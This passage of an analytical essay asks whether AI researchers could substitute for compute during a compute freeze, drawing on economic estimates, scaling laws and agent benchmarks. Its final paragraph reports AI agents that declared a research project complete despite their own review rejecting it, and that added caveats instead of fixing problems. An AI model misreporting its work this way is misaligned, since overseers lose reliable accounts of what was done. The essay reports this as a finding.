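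The training figures are also too low. Whitfill and Wu add up the compute behind each company's models in Epoch AI's list of notable models, and repeat the previous year's figure when a company released nothing major. For OpenAI, this implies research compute worth about $30 million for 2023 and 2024, although the company reportedly spent $1 billion in 2024 alone. A constant shortfall would be harmless here too. But if the shortfall grew, compute per researcher rose faster than the data show, and the true σ for raw compute is higher than 2.58.

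The staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business data provider, and include people in operations and product jobs. Companies that sell chatbots have probably hired many such people since 2022, so the number of researchers probably grew more slowly than total staff. If the imaginary company's researchers had grown only 10-fold while its staff grew 25-fold, σ would be 3.0 for raw compute and 0.33 for frontier experiments.

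The best wage data are DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit. Whitfill and Wu filled in the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary was always 40% of total pay. If company shares became a larger part of researchers' pay, wages rose faster than the data show. If wages rose 20-fold relative to compute prices instead of 10-fold, the estimates in the example become 2.0 and 0.52. None of these changes moves either estimate across 1.

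It is harder to tell how much the results reflect companies' responses to prices. A successful company may raise pay, hire more people and buy more chips at the same time. If it adds chips faster than people, this will look like substitution in the raw-compute regression and make the estimate of σ too high. In the frontier regression, only staff numbers are left to explain, so hiring more people in years of high pay lowers the estimate and could even make it negative.

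Whitfill and Wu try to avoid this problem by using local wages for skilled workers as an instrument, a variable that should affect a company's choice only through the wages it pays. The results hardly change. But local wages tend to rise over time, and compute per employee rose too, so the instrument may not separate the effect of wages from other trends. It is also a fairly weak predictor of the wage-to-compute price ratio in the frontier version, with a test statistic of 9.9 where economists usually want at least 10.

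The method also assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. One critic guessed that Anthropic's research output would rise 1.5-fold if it doubled its researchers but only 1.18-fold if it doubled its chips, yet thought the company spent over three times as much on compute as on wages. If these guesses are right, the ratio of compute spending to wages is about nine times what it would be with the cheapest mix. For OpenAI, reported 2024 spending on salaries and research compute would put it at about 3.5 times, if the same guesses about output applied there.

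A company might buy more compute than its current research needs because new staff take time to train and manage, and because chips can also earn revenue from customers or be kept for use when AI systems do the research. If these motives became stronger over time, they would make compute look like a better substitute for researchers than it is.

The last row of the table seems to put σ for raw compute below 1. With equal weights, a thousand times as many researchers would produce about 16 times the research effort if σ is 0.89, compared with 330 times if it is 2.58. The adjustment assumes that efficiency doubles every eight months and treats better algorithms as a fall in the price of compute. But better algorithms also give each researcher more useful compute, and the adjustment appears to change only the price.

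In the example, algorithmic efficiency would grow about 33,000-fold in ten years. Adjusting only the price for this growth would lower σ from 2.6 to about 0.5, while adjusting both price and quantity would lower it to 1.3. The estimate of 0.89 is therefore poor evidence that σ is below 1. But the example does show that the estimate of 2.58 depends on ignoring algorithmic progress, and that accounting for it brings σ closer to 1.

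### An earlier study of computer vision

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) collected 136 computer vision results, 96 in image classification and 40 in object detection, from models published between 2012 and 2021. For each result, they compared the improvement over earlier models with the compute used to train the model and the "human capital" of its authors. To measure human capital, they trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine-learning publications to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal from the authors' records.

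In the combined data, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15 to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with 0.28 to 0.30% faster progress. The estimated effects across all the models imply that a laboratory should spend 29 to 44% of its research budget on compute. Compute made up 59% of OpenAI's reported spending on salaries and research compute.

These figures assume that σ is 1. To test this, Besiroglu and colleagues added the squared gap between the logarithms of human capital and compute to their regression. This term should make no difference if σ is 1. Their estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1 and were slightly higher for the tasks with the most data.

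The study measures something different from research under a compute freeze, so its apparent support for the middle of the disputed range may not apply there. It counts the compute used for each published model but not for the trials before it. A larger model can also be more accurate without any new idea, so some of the measured progress comes from scale rather than better algorithms. The human-capital score predicts how well a paper will be received, which is only loosely related to how much thinking went into it. The test also relies on an approximation that is accurate only when σ is near 1, so it could miss a σ far from 1.

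### What ten times the compute would do

Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the program would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". Since 10 to the power 0.7 is about 5, this implies an elasticity of 0.7, so 1% more compute would make progress about 0.7% faster. If a company spends efficiently, that elasticity should be close to compute's share of its research spending. The 0.7 figure is not far above the 59% for OpenAI, and it fits an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that researchers account for about a third of the cost of developing frontier models.

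This 0.7 is a guess about adding compute for the same researchers. It is not an estimate of σ, because almost any σ can fit it if the compute weight, a, changes to match. The table shows what the guess would imply for a thousandfold larger workforce on fixed compute, assuming that the program's speed is proportional to research effort.

| σ | Compute weight that fits the guess | Research effort with 1,000 times the labor |
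|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 7.9 |
| 2.58 | 0.54 | about 290 |

So even if the guess is exactly right, we can't infer much from it about how far researchers can replace compute. It does suggest that labor should get less than equal weight, since the compute weight is above 0.5 in every row. But informed people disagree about this too. The critic guesses that each doubling of chips would multiply Anthropic's output by 1.18, in which case ten times the compute would make research only about 1.7 times faster.

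### Laboratories with few chips

If researchers could easily replace compute, companies with few chips should be able to keep up by relying on their staff. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that has built competitive models with far fewer chips than OpenAI, is the obvious example. Whitfill and Wu's data include it only for 2023 and 2024. Their regressions remove constant differences between companies, so the results reflect how DeepSeek changed from one year to the next, not the fact that it had fewer chips than the others.

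Denain and Wu's figures for Z.ai and MiniMax are more informative. In the periods they cover, Z.ai's budget for research and development compute was about 1/23 of OpenAI's, and MiniMax's was about 1/35. Yet final training runs took only 12% of Z.ai's budget and 23% of MiniMax's. Despite having fewer chips, neither company gave up experiments to put nearly everything into the final run, which suggests that they found experiments hard to replace. MiniMax put a larger share into final runs than OpenAI, but two companies are too few to tell whether budget size was the reason.

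Good models from such a company don't by themselves show that σ is high, because laboratories can use ideas that others have used their own compute to test. Moonshot, for example, started from an optimizer that Jordan's group had already tested. A company can also copy a published design or learn from a competitor's model. In a worldwide compute freeze, companies could not borrow ideas from laboratories with more chips, because there would be none. Selection is also a problem, since people hear about the companies that did well with few chips and rarely about those that failed.

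Better evidence would come from a laboratory that suddenly lost much of its experimental compute but kept its researchers. If its algorithms kept improving at nearly the same rate without relying on other laboratories' ideas, researchers would be good substitutes for compute, at least for a cut of that size.

### Experiments that could measure σ

The most direct method would be for a company to randomly vary how much labor and experimental compute its teams get, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues call this ideal but expensive. Varying the amount of AI labor instead of human labor would be cheaper. A survey would be cheaper still, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

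It would be hard to distinguish the values of σ using the survey, because a doubling is too small a change. The next table shows how much research effort would rise if labor grew and compute stayed fixed, with a = 0.5.

| σ | Labor × 2 | Labor × 10 | Labor × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 |

A manager would have to distinguish a 38% gain from a 41% gain to tell whether σ was 0.71 or 1, and nobody can judge research progress that precisely. The survey could still give a useful estimate of a, but estimating σ would require questions about much larger changes, which managers have never experienced.

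AI labor makes large changes practical. A company could give one team a hundred times as many AI agents as another, with the same compute for experiments, and the predicted results would differ almost tenfold between the lowest and highest σ in the table. This test would also measure the kind of labor that matters in a freeze. But the company would have to count the chips running the agents separately from those used for experiments, and if the agents were worse than people at choosing experiments, a poor result might reflect that rather than a shortage of compute.

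A company could also cut a team's compute to a tenth without changing its staff. With a = 0.5, the formula predicts that the team would keep 24% of its former research effort if σ is 0.71, 32% if it is 1, and 46% if it is 2.58. This trial would be easier to arrange than hiring ten times as many people. The team would need enough time to change how it works, because a short trial would mostly measure the disruption.

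To settle whether the right input is raw compute or frontier experiments, any of these designs would also have to vary the size of the model that the new methods must improve. If teams working on larger models need proportionally more compute to make the same progress, the frontier version is right. Only a company with a great deal of compute could run that test near the frontier. The teams would also have to work on separate problems, or at least not share results, so that a team with little compute couldn't benefit from another team's experiments.

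Whitfill and Wu wrote in 2025 that they planned to run randomized trials. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still called the 2025 findings inconclusive. They listed the randomized trials and the manager survey among the data they wanted from companies, and cited no results from either. Forethought's 2024 interviews are the closest thing to such a survey. The interviewers asked each researcher to pick a past project that had lasted at least a month and say how much faster it would have gone with abundant AI labor but the company's normal compute. AI companies already decide how much compute each team receives, so they may have run unpublished trials of their own.

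## Can small experiments replace large ones?

In the frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed stock of chips supports much more research if researchers can learn a lot from small runs. The dispute over compute therefore depends partly on how often results from small models hold for large ones.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

Researchers extrapolate with scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as its training compute rises. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A typical law is

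loss = irreducible loss + k × C^(−α)

C is the compute used to train the model. The irreducible loss comes from randomness in the text that no model could predict. Researchers estimate k and α from a series of small runs. The second term, the reducible loss, forms a straight line on logarithmic axes, so they can extend the line to the size of the run they are planning. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates α at 0.093 for small Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. At that rate, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss.

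Suppose a method's reducible loss is k × C^(−α), where C is training compute measured in multiples of the smallest test. A new method that lowers k without changing α saves the same fraction of compute at every size, so one small comparison is enough to measure the saving. If the new method changes α, which method is better can depend on size. For example, if the old method's reducible loss is 1.00 × C^(−0.05) and the new one's is 1.10 × C^(−0.06), the new method's loss is 10% higher in the smallest test but becomes lower above about 14,000 times that compute.

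| Compute | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

At the smallest size, the old method matches the new one with 15% of the compute, so a researcher who tested only at that size would discard the new method. At the largest size, the old method would need about six times as much compute as the new one to match it.

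A more careful researcher could predict this from the trend. Over the first three sizes, the new method's disadvantage shrinks from 10% to 5%, and extending the two lines puts the crossing at about 14,000. But the prediction is sensitive to small errors. If the researcher drew the lines through the first and third sizes, a 1% error in the comparison at the third would move the predicted crossing to about 2,500 or 190,000, depending on its direction.

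Even experts have extrapolated wrongly from small experiments. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws implying that developers should use most of any extra compute to train a larger model and relatively little to train on more text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, a rule called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for how much extra compute a developer needs when following the older rule. The extra is almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training). At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 training budgets, a developer using the older rule needs 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and at 10^24 FLOP about 18 times as much.

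Later researchers traced the error to the small size of the models, to leaving some parameters out of the count, and to a warm-up period of fixed length at the start of every run. Better analysis could have fixed the last two without larger runs, which somewhat supports the idea that abundant, careful thinking would make small experiments more informative.

### How much past progress depended on scale?

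The eight-month doubling time estimated for 2012 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations produced it. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the innovations, including the switch from the earlier LSTM design to Transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

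They then trained a series of Transformers and LSTMs with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The LSTMs had an α of only 0.067, so the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at a higher loss to 29-fold at a lower one. An early-style Transformer had an α of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's. The refinements since 2017 therefore seem to help about equally at every size.

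Extended to 2023 training budgets, these results give a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a log scale, 88% of that gain comes from switching to Transformers and to Chinchilla scaling, both of which help more at larger sizes. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold. Methods therefore improved about 2.1-fold a year for a developer whose budget grew with the field's, but about 1.3-fold a year for one who stayed at 10^16 FLOP.

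Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar comparison for 2017 to 2025, using an earlier version of the study with higher totals. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months when compute grew and every 13 months when it was fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the progress at fixed compute still came from the Transformer.

The totals are very uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their lines to more than ten thousand times the compute of their largest runs. Changing the gap between the two values of α by 25% up or down moves the total from 3,360-fold to between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. They may also have underrated the LSTM, since researchers have spent far more effort learning how to train large Transformers.

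Researchers may still be able to discover such methods with small runs. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, chips that Nvidia released in 2017, and could already see the Transformer's growing advantage. But they knew which design to test and how to train it. They warn that researchers without that knowledge may overlook a method whose benefit looks modest in small runs, or discard one that does worse at first.

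The study also leaves out most improvements in training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared changes in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo 2 with changes in public training data over roughly the same years. The data changes mattered more in their small runs, but they call it naive to conclude from this that most progress came from data.

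Small runs can also mislead about data. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering out low-quality text helps at small amounts of compute, but that the benefit shrinks as compute grows, until the ranking reverses and it is best not to filter at all. The gain from the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of a model for each token, may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites one paper's estimate of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and another's of 20-fold at 10^20. Both papers found that the gain grows with compute.

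### Does reinforcement learning work in small tests?

Most of this evidence concerns pretraining, where loss is a smooth measure that researchers can extrapolate. Reinforcement learning is harder to study. In the version used for reasoning models, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces successful attempts. Forethought thinks this method is probably the largest single advance of the last few years.

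Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from. If a small model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 1,000 attempts will usually contain nothing to reinforce. A larger model that solves it once in ten attempts will produce about 100 successes. A test on a small model could therefore show no benefit from a method that works well in a frontier model. Forethought adds that in several papers, small models plateaued far below larger ones.

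Forethought found no study that measures how the benefit of reinforcement learning changes with compute, and calls the question deeply uncertain. Reinforcement learning also comes after several other stages of training, each of which can affect the result. Its main value may be in helping models with unfamiliar tasks, for which researchers have no agreed measure. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues noted that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, but wanted more data on whether this works at the frontier.

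### What did known innovations cost to develop?

Another way to judge small experiments is to look at how much compute inventors used. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

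The amounts of compute were often tiny. The original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute, mostly because they did the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors could test them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time.

Barnett then estimated that about half of the papers' experiments would have fitted under a cap on total compute set at what OpenAI used to train GPT-2. About half would also have fitted under a hardware cap of eight H100s, the Nvidia chips that many companies used in 2024. He concluded that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

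A freeze would be much milder than either cap, since the companies would keep all the chips they have. Experiments could still be a constraint, however, because Barnett counted only those in the paper that introduced each innovation. He left out failed attempts that nobody published, earlier work that the inventors built on, and most of the later tests of whether the method worked in larger models. Muon's history suggests that these later tests can matter a great deal.

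The count also gives every innovation equal weight. If two changes produced most of the gain, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, half of the innovations could account for almost all of the progress or very little of it. The Transformer, which contributed the most, would have fit easily under both caps. Someone working under a cap could also have used less compute than the original inventors did, so the half that exceeded it were not necessarily out of reach.

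Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the compute used per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the training compute of notable models. If both trends hold for the same years, the experiments behind a typical innovation shrank by more than a third each year relative to the models they were meant to improve. That would mean inventors were getting useful results with a shrinking fraction of the compute in a frontier run, although the figures don't measure how much checking others had to do afterwards.

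The experiments were still getting bigger in absolute terms. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP, which Barnett estimates is 10 to 100 times less than it took to train a frontier model in 2025.

### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

Even if researchers need large experiments, better algorithms might reduce the compute those experiments require. Davidson counts experiments at a given level of capability, so doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the number a company can run. The number of experiments would then grow along with the number of AI researchers, even with a fixed stock of chips. By Whitfill and Wu's count, the number of frontier experiments, n, stays the same because the frontier run becomes more efficient too.

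Both claims are correct because they are about different quantities. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute for experiments and uses 10 units for its largest training run. Suppose also that its algorithms become 100 times as efficient while its chips stay fixed.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | 100 | 100 |
| Compute for the largest training run | 10 | 10 |
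| Compute to match the best model from before | 10 | 0.1 |
| Possible experiments with models that good | 10 | 1,000 |
| Possible experiments at 1% of the largest run | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Davidson counts the experiments in the fourth row, and Whitfill and Wu count something like those in the fifth. Which count matters depends on what the company wants to learn. If it wants AI researchers as capable as today's that cost less to run, it can test ideas on models of that capability, and these tests need less and less compute. If it wants the best possible model from its largest run, it needs to know what will work at 10 units. It would still have to extrapolate a hundredfold from a test at 0.1 units, however capable the test model is.

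Gundlach and colleagues found that a method's benefit changes with the compute used in the run, which supports Whitfill and Wu here. Better algorithms don't bring a test's compute any closer to that of a frontier run.

But a company doesn't have to use its full compute on every new model. It could keep capability fixed for a while and let its training runs shrink as its algorithms improved. In the example, the largest run would fall to 0.1 units and n would rise 100-fold, even by Whitfill and Wu's definition. The company would get AI researchers that need less compute, and could use them later to build a more capable system. However, it would be developing methods for small runs. When it returned to runs of 10 units, some of those methods might no longer help, and it might have missed others that only help at that size.

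### Has a shortage of large experiments slowed progress before?

Davidson also has a historical argument against the frontier count. He says that over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If the number of these experiments were a constraint, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

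His later comments in an online discussion of the note weaken the argument. He guessed that the number of near-frontier experiments had fallen only a little, and said that companies might have expanded experiments and training runs at the same pace. If that number has hardly changed, steady progress is very little evidence of what would happen if it fell.

The argument has a problem even if n did fall, because the number of researchers was growing. Davidson guessed that research labor rose about 100-fold over the decade, or perhaps 10-fold after allowing for less able recruits and duplicated work. Suppose a company could run three times as many frontier experiments ten years ago as it can now, with a tenth of the effective labor. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights today, the formula implies its research effort has since roughly tripled. So even a formula with a low ceiling doesn't predict the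 slowdown Davidson looked for.

The claim that progress did not slow is also weaker than it seems. Methods that help more at larger sizes raise measured efficiency whenever training runs grow, even if researchers discover nothing new. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models that all use the same methods. Efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Some of the past decade's steady progress could have come from larger training runs in this way, in which case the discovery of new methods may have slowed without anyone noticing.

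Barnett's trend is better support for Davidson, since it suggests that inventors have learned to work with smaller fractions of a frontier run, which would mean x has been rising. But the trend doesn't show that x could rise a thousandfold while compute stayed fixed.

### Separate efficiencies for experiments and AI researchers

In Whitfill and Wu's model with raw compute, better algorithms increase the number of AI researchers but not the value of experimental compute, so research effort has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1. Davidson counts experiments instead. If better algorithms raise the number of researchers and the number of experiments by the same factor, research effort rises by that factor too, whatever σ is. For example, a company with twice as many researchers and twice as many equally useful experiments can do twice as much research.

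In a forum discussion of the paper, its authors accepted this point for the raw-compute version, provided that the same improvements help both inputs. That condition may not hold, because experiments mostly use compute to train models, while AI researchers use it to run trained models, and some improvements help only one of these uses.

The discussion produced a model with two efficiencies, one for experiments (A_exp) and one for the AI researchers' cognitive labor (A_cog):

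rate of increase of A_exp ∝ A_exp^φ₁ × R^λ

rate of increase of A_cog ∝ A_cog^φ₂ × R^λ

The two inputs to research effort, R, are now A_exp times the experimental compute and A_cog times the inference compute. The parameters φ₁ and φ₂ describe how past progress affects further progress, and λ allows for losses from working in parallel, as before. The next table shows research effort as a multiple of today's if A_cog rises 100-fold while the stock of chips stays fixed, with a = 0.5.

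| Rise in A_exp | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 10-fold | 24 | 28 | 32 |
| 100-fold | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If experiments become even 10 times as efficient, research effort rises at least 24-fold, and the value of σ makes little difference to the result. The efficiency of experiments then matters more than σ, although most of the debate has been about σ.

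When σ is below 1, the slower of the two efficiencies eventually holds back the other. Participants in the discussion worked out that cognitive labor can then grow explosively if φ + λ is above 1 for both efficiencies. The only other way is for φ₂ alone to exceed 1, in which case a constant number of human researchers would be enough. Whitfill and Wu's original model allows only the second possibility when σ is below 1, and they consider it implausible. The condition on φ + λ is much easier to meet.

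None of this helps if researchers need a fixed number of experiments at a fixed fraction of frontier scale, because algorithmic efficiency then cancels out of n. The first row of the table would apply no matter how efficient algorithms became, unless x rose or the company let its training runs shrink.

### What changes when the frontier stops growing?

In a freeze, the largest training run would stop growing in raw compute unless a company took chips from elsewhere. Methods would then stop gaining value just from runs getting larger. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that such gains were an important part of past progress. Chan and colleagues note that historical estimates of the returns to research effort would therefore be too high for a period of fixed compute.

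It is hard to say how large the overestimate is. The slower rates of progress at fixed compute come from runs of 10^16 or 10^18 FLOP. Forethought puts today's largest training runs at about 10^26 FLOP, at least 100 million times as much. It also suggests that each new scale makes a new set of methods worth finding, and that researchers have had little time to explore the latest set. If so, progress could be fast for a while after a freeze began. This is a reason to distrust the old rates, but it doesn't support any particular new one.

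A freeze would also make extrapolation easier in one respect. Whitfill and Wu point out that algorithms that suit one generation of models may suit the next, larger one less well. If the largest models stayed the same size, researchers would avoid this problem. They could compare each final run with the small tests that came before it, and use what they learned for the next run at the same size. Today, by the time they have the results of a large run, their company is usually planning a larger one.

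A company in a freeze could run more experiments every time its algorithms improved, by Davidson's count, while by Whitfill and Wu's the number would stay where it was when the freeze began. OpenAI's nine-to-one split in 2024 gives a rough idea of that number. If all the research and development compute outside final training runs had gone to experiments, OpenAI could have run about 900, each using 1% as much compute as that year's final runs combined. Millions of AI researchers would have to share those 900 or find out how to learn as much from much smaller ones.

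## What could a large AI workforce do to need less compute?

Millions of AI researchers who share a fixed number of chips could use their extra thinking time to waste less compute, or to learn more from the compute they use. The gains from cutting waste are limited. If half of a company's experimental compute does useful work, removing all the waste doubles the useful work. More generally, a process with efficiency e can improve by a factor of at most 1/e, which is 4 at 25% efficiency and 1.11 at 90%.

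A limit on how much can be learned from each experiment is harder to calculate. Learning more depends on judgment, and AI systems have so far shown less judgment than coding skill.

### How much compute do experiments waste?

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, already run experiments on their own, so researchers can measure how much compute they waste. *ComputeWise* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives agents research questions and a simulated GPU, the type of chip most developers use for training. The simulated chip replays the timing and results of real runs, so the test takes little compute. Eight models from leading companies spent only 52% of their GPU time on work needed to answer the questions. An agent that wasted nothing would get 1.9 times as much useful work from the same chips.

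In one task, the agent had to choose among nine optimizers for training a language model. Within half an hour of training, it was clear that eight could not meet the standard. Suppose a full run takes 20 hours. Running all nine to the end would take 180 hours. Stopping the eight failures after half an hour would cut the total to 24 hours, a 7.5-fold saving. The saving grows with more bad candidates, but it can't exceed 40-fold, because each candidate still has to run for half an hour.

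Stopping runs early is safe only if early results predict late ones. A strict rule would discard a method that starts slowly and wins later, just as small runs can rule out a method that wins in large ones. Agents do at least seem better at monitoring runs than at launching them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents inside the company succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 35% of those that involve launching them.

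Bugs waste compute too. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a model, and 6% of their 5,391 jobs failed. If the failed jobs ran as long as the others, preventing them would free about 6% of the compute, or less if most crashed early. A bug that lets a run finish with a misleading result could waste more compute, because researchers may base later runs on it. Abundant labor should help, since careful researchers can check the code and try it on a tiny model before launching the full run. But according to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

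Chips also sit idle in the middle of jobs. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day project in which agents did research on post-training with 3,315 GPU-hours available. Jobs held the GPUs for 93% of that time, but the GPUs were computing for only about 75% of it. In reinforcement learning, each step waited for the longest attempt in its batch, which left GPUs almost idle for 155 GPU-hours. Starting up jobs and evaluations took about 90 more.

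| Waste | Measurement | Largest gain from removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded runs and idle chips | 52% of GPU time needed (*ComputeWise*) | 1.9-fold |
| GPUs not computing | Computing 75% of the time (*Athanor*) | 1.3-fold |
| Failed jobs | 6% of jobs (*RSI Arena*) | 1.06-fold |

Multiplied together, these gains come to about 2.7-fold. That is too high, because the categories overlap and the measurements come from agents working alone, not from companies where human researchers already stop bad runs. With σ = 0.71 and equal weights, a one-time 2.7-fold gain in useful experimental compute would raise the ceiling on research effort from 5.7 times today's level to about 15 times.

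### Faster code on the same chips

Even a busy chip may be running slow code. AI systems have already improved kernels, the small programs that carry out the heaviest calculations. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* cites an AI method that improved on the best human versions of one kernel by over 15%. That kernel is used in AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins.

A faster kernel speeds up only the part of a run that uses it. If a kernel takes up 10% of the running time, making it 15% faster shortens the whole run by just 1.3%. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests variations of programs, cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by about 1%. That saves a lot of money on a large run, but it barely changes how many experiments a company has the compute to do.

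Anthropic reported a far larger number in June 2026. Its models' speed-up on a task of making training code run faster had risen from about 3-fold to about 52-fold. This compares the running time of one piece of code before and after the model worked on it, so it doesn't measure how much faster research gets done. The speed-up depends on how slow the code was at first, and developers have usually already tuned the code for their large runs. The same fixes won't work a second time. Researchers still have to decide what to train and work out what the results mean.

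Agents gain much less when they start from good code. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, gave six models the NanoGPT speedrun as it stood in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each run had a budget of up to $10,000, which covered both compute and running the model itself. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

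Human contributors had made the speedrun 33 times faster in 82 steps since May 2024, or about 4.4% per step on average. They did this partly with new methods such as Muon, which alone cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. A new method can save more than any cleanup of the old calculations because it changes which calculations a run needs, but researchers have to find it first.

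### Routes that need few training runs

Some improvements need little or no training. A developer can test better scaffolding on an existing model, which takes only inference compute. Theory can also lead to methods that do the same mathematics more efficiently. Most of the nine innovations in Barnett's catalog that took negligible compute were of this kind.

It is less clear whether finding better data would save compute. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data sets, gave an agent 11,000 hours on H100 chips to find the best mixture of training data for a small model that handles images and text. The agent's mixture raised the overall score to 62.8%, from 58.8% for the best mixture the company's staff had found with more than 200,000 H100-hours. The agent used about one-eighteenth as much compute as the staff, but it started from their findings. At the $3.49 per GPU-hour that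 *Athanor* uses, 11,000 hours would cost about $38,000. That is about 170 times what each researcher would have had for the year if OpenAI had divided its 2024 experimental budget among 20 million AI researchers.

With σ below 1, the CES function is a "weakest link" formula, in which one fixed input is enough to stop research from speeding up. Davidson, in his note for Forethought, suggests that AI research may have a "strongest link" instead. Developers might reach superintelligence by extrapolating from small runs, designing better experiments, building better scaffolding, or having models generate data for their own improvement, and only one of these has to work. Each route has its own σ, and companies will choose whichever best suits abundant labor.

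For example, suppose the usual route has σ = 0.71 and equal weights, so that research effort can never exceed 5.7 times today's. Suppose another route produces only a tenth as much today but has σ = 1. With 1,000 times the labor, the usual route gives 4.9 times today's research effort and the other gives 3.2 times. The other route overtakes at about 2,600 times the labor, and with a million times the labor it gives 100 times today's effort, even though nobody would notice from today's research that it mattered.

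The argument works only if at least one route can make a lot of progress with little compute, and nobody has shown that one can. Scaffolding may stop helping once it has brought out what the model can do, and developers would then have to train a better model. Theoretical ideas may also need large tests, as Muon did. A skeptic could therefore see the routes as parts of one process, in which progress on the parts that need little compute eventually makes the parts that need more compute more important.

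### Can AI systems tell which experiments are worth running?

Two of the speedrun's most active contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. If that is typical of AI research, choosing ideas better could save a lot of compute. Suppose 5 out of every 100 ideas work. Testing every idea would take 20 experiments per success. A researcher who could recognize 80% of the good ideas and 80% of the bad ones in advance would test 4 good ideas and 19 bad ones, which is fewer than 6 experiments per success. Losing one good idea would matter little, because AI researchers could easily produce more.

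Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can, in some situations, predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. *TasteVal* (2026) calls skill at choosing experiments "experimental taste" and measures it as a compute multiplier, the factor by which better choices increase effective experimental compute. At the recent rate, the multiplier doubles for every 4.6 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score for general capability. In the CES formula, such a multiplier raises the ceiling by the same factor, so better taste could overcome a limit that more researchers of the same quality could not. *TasteVal*'s forecasts assume that this rate will continue and also depend on assumptions about parts of research taste that it didn't measure.

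Tests of whole research projects are less encouraging. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues describe giving agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, computing power and a budget for running the model. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The trade publication R&D World reports that the scores were 2 and 1 out of 6.

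The two agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets for thinking, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, although its own review had just rejected the paper. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but quickly dropped them because of results from poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never changed direction after that. When automated reviews identified problems, the agents added caveats instead of running better experiments.

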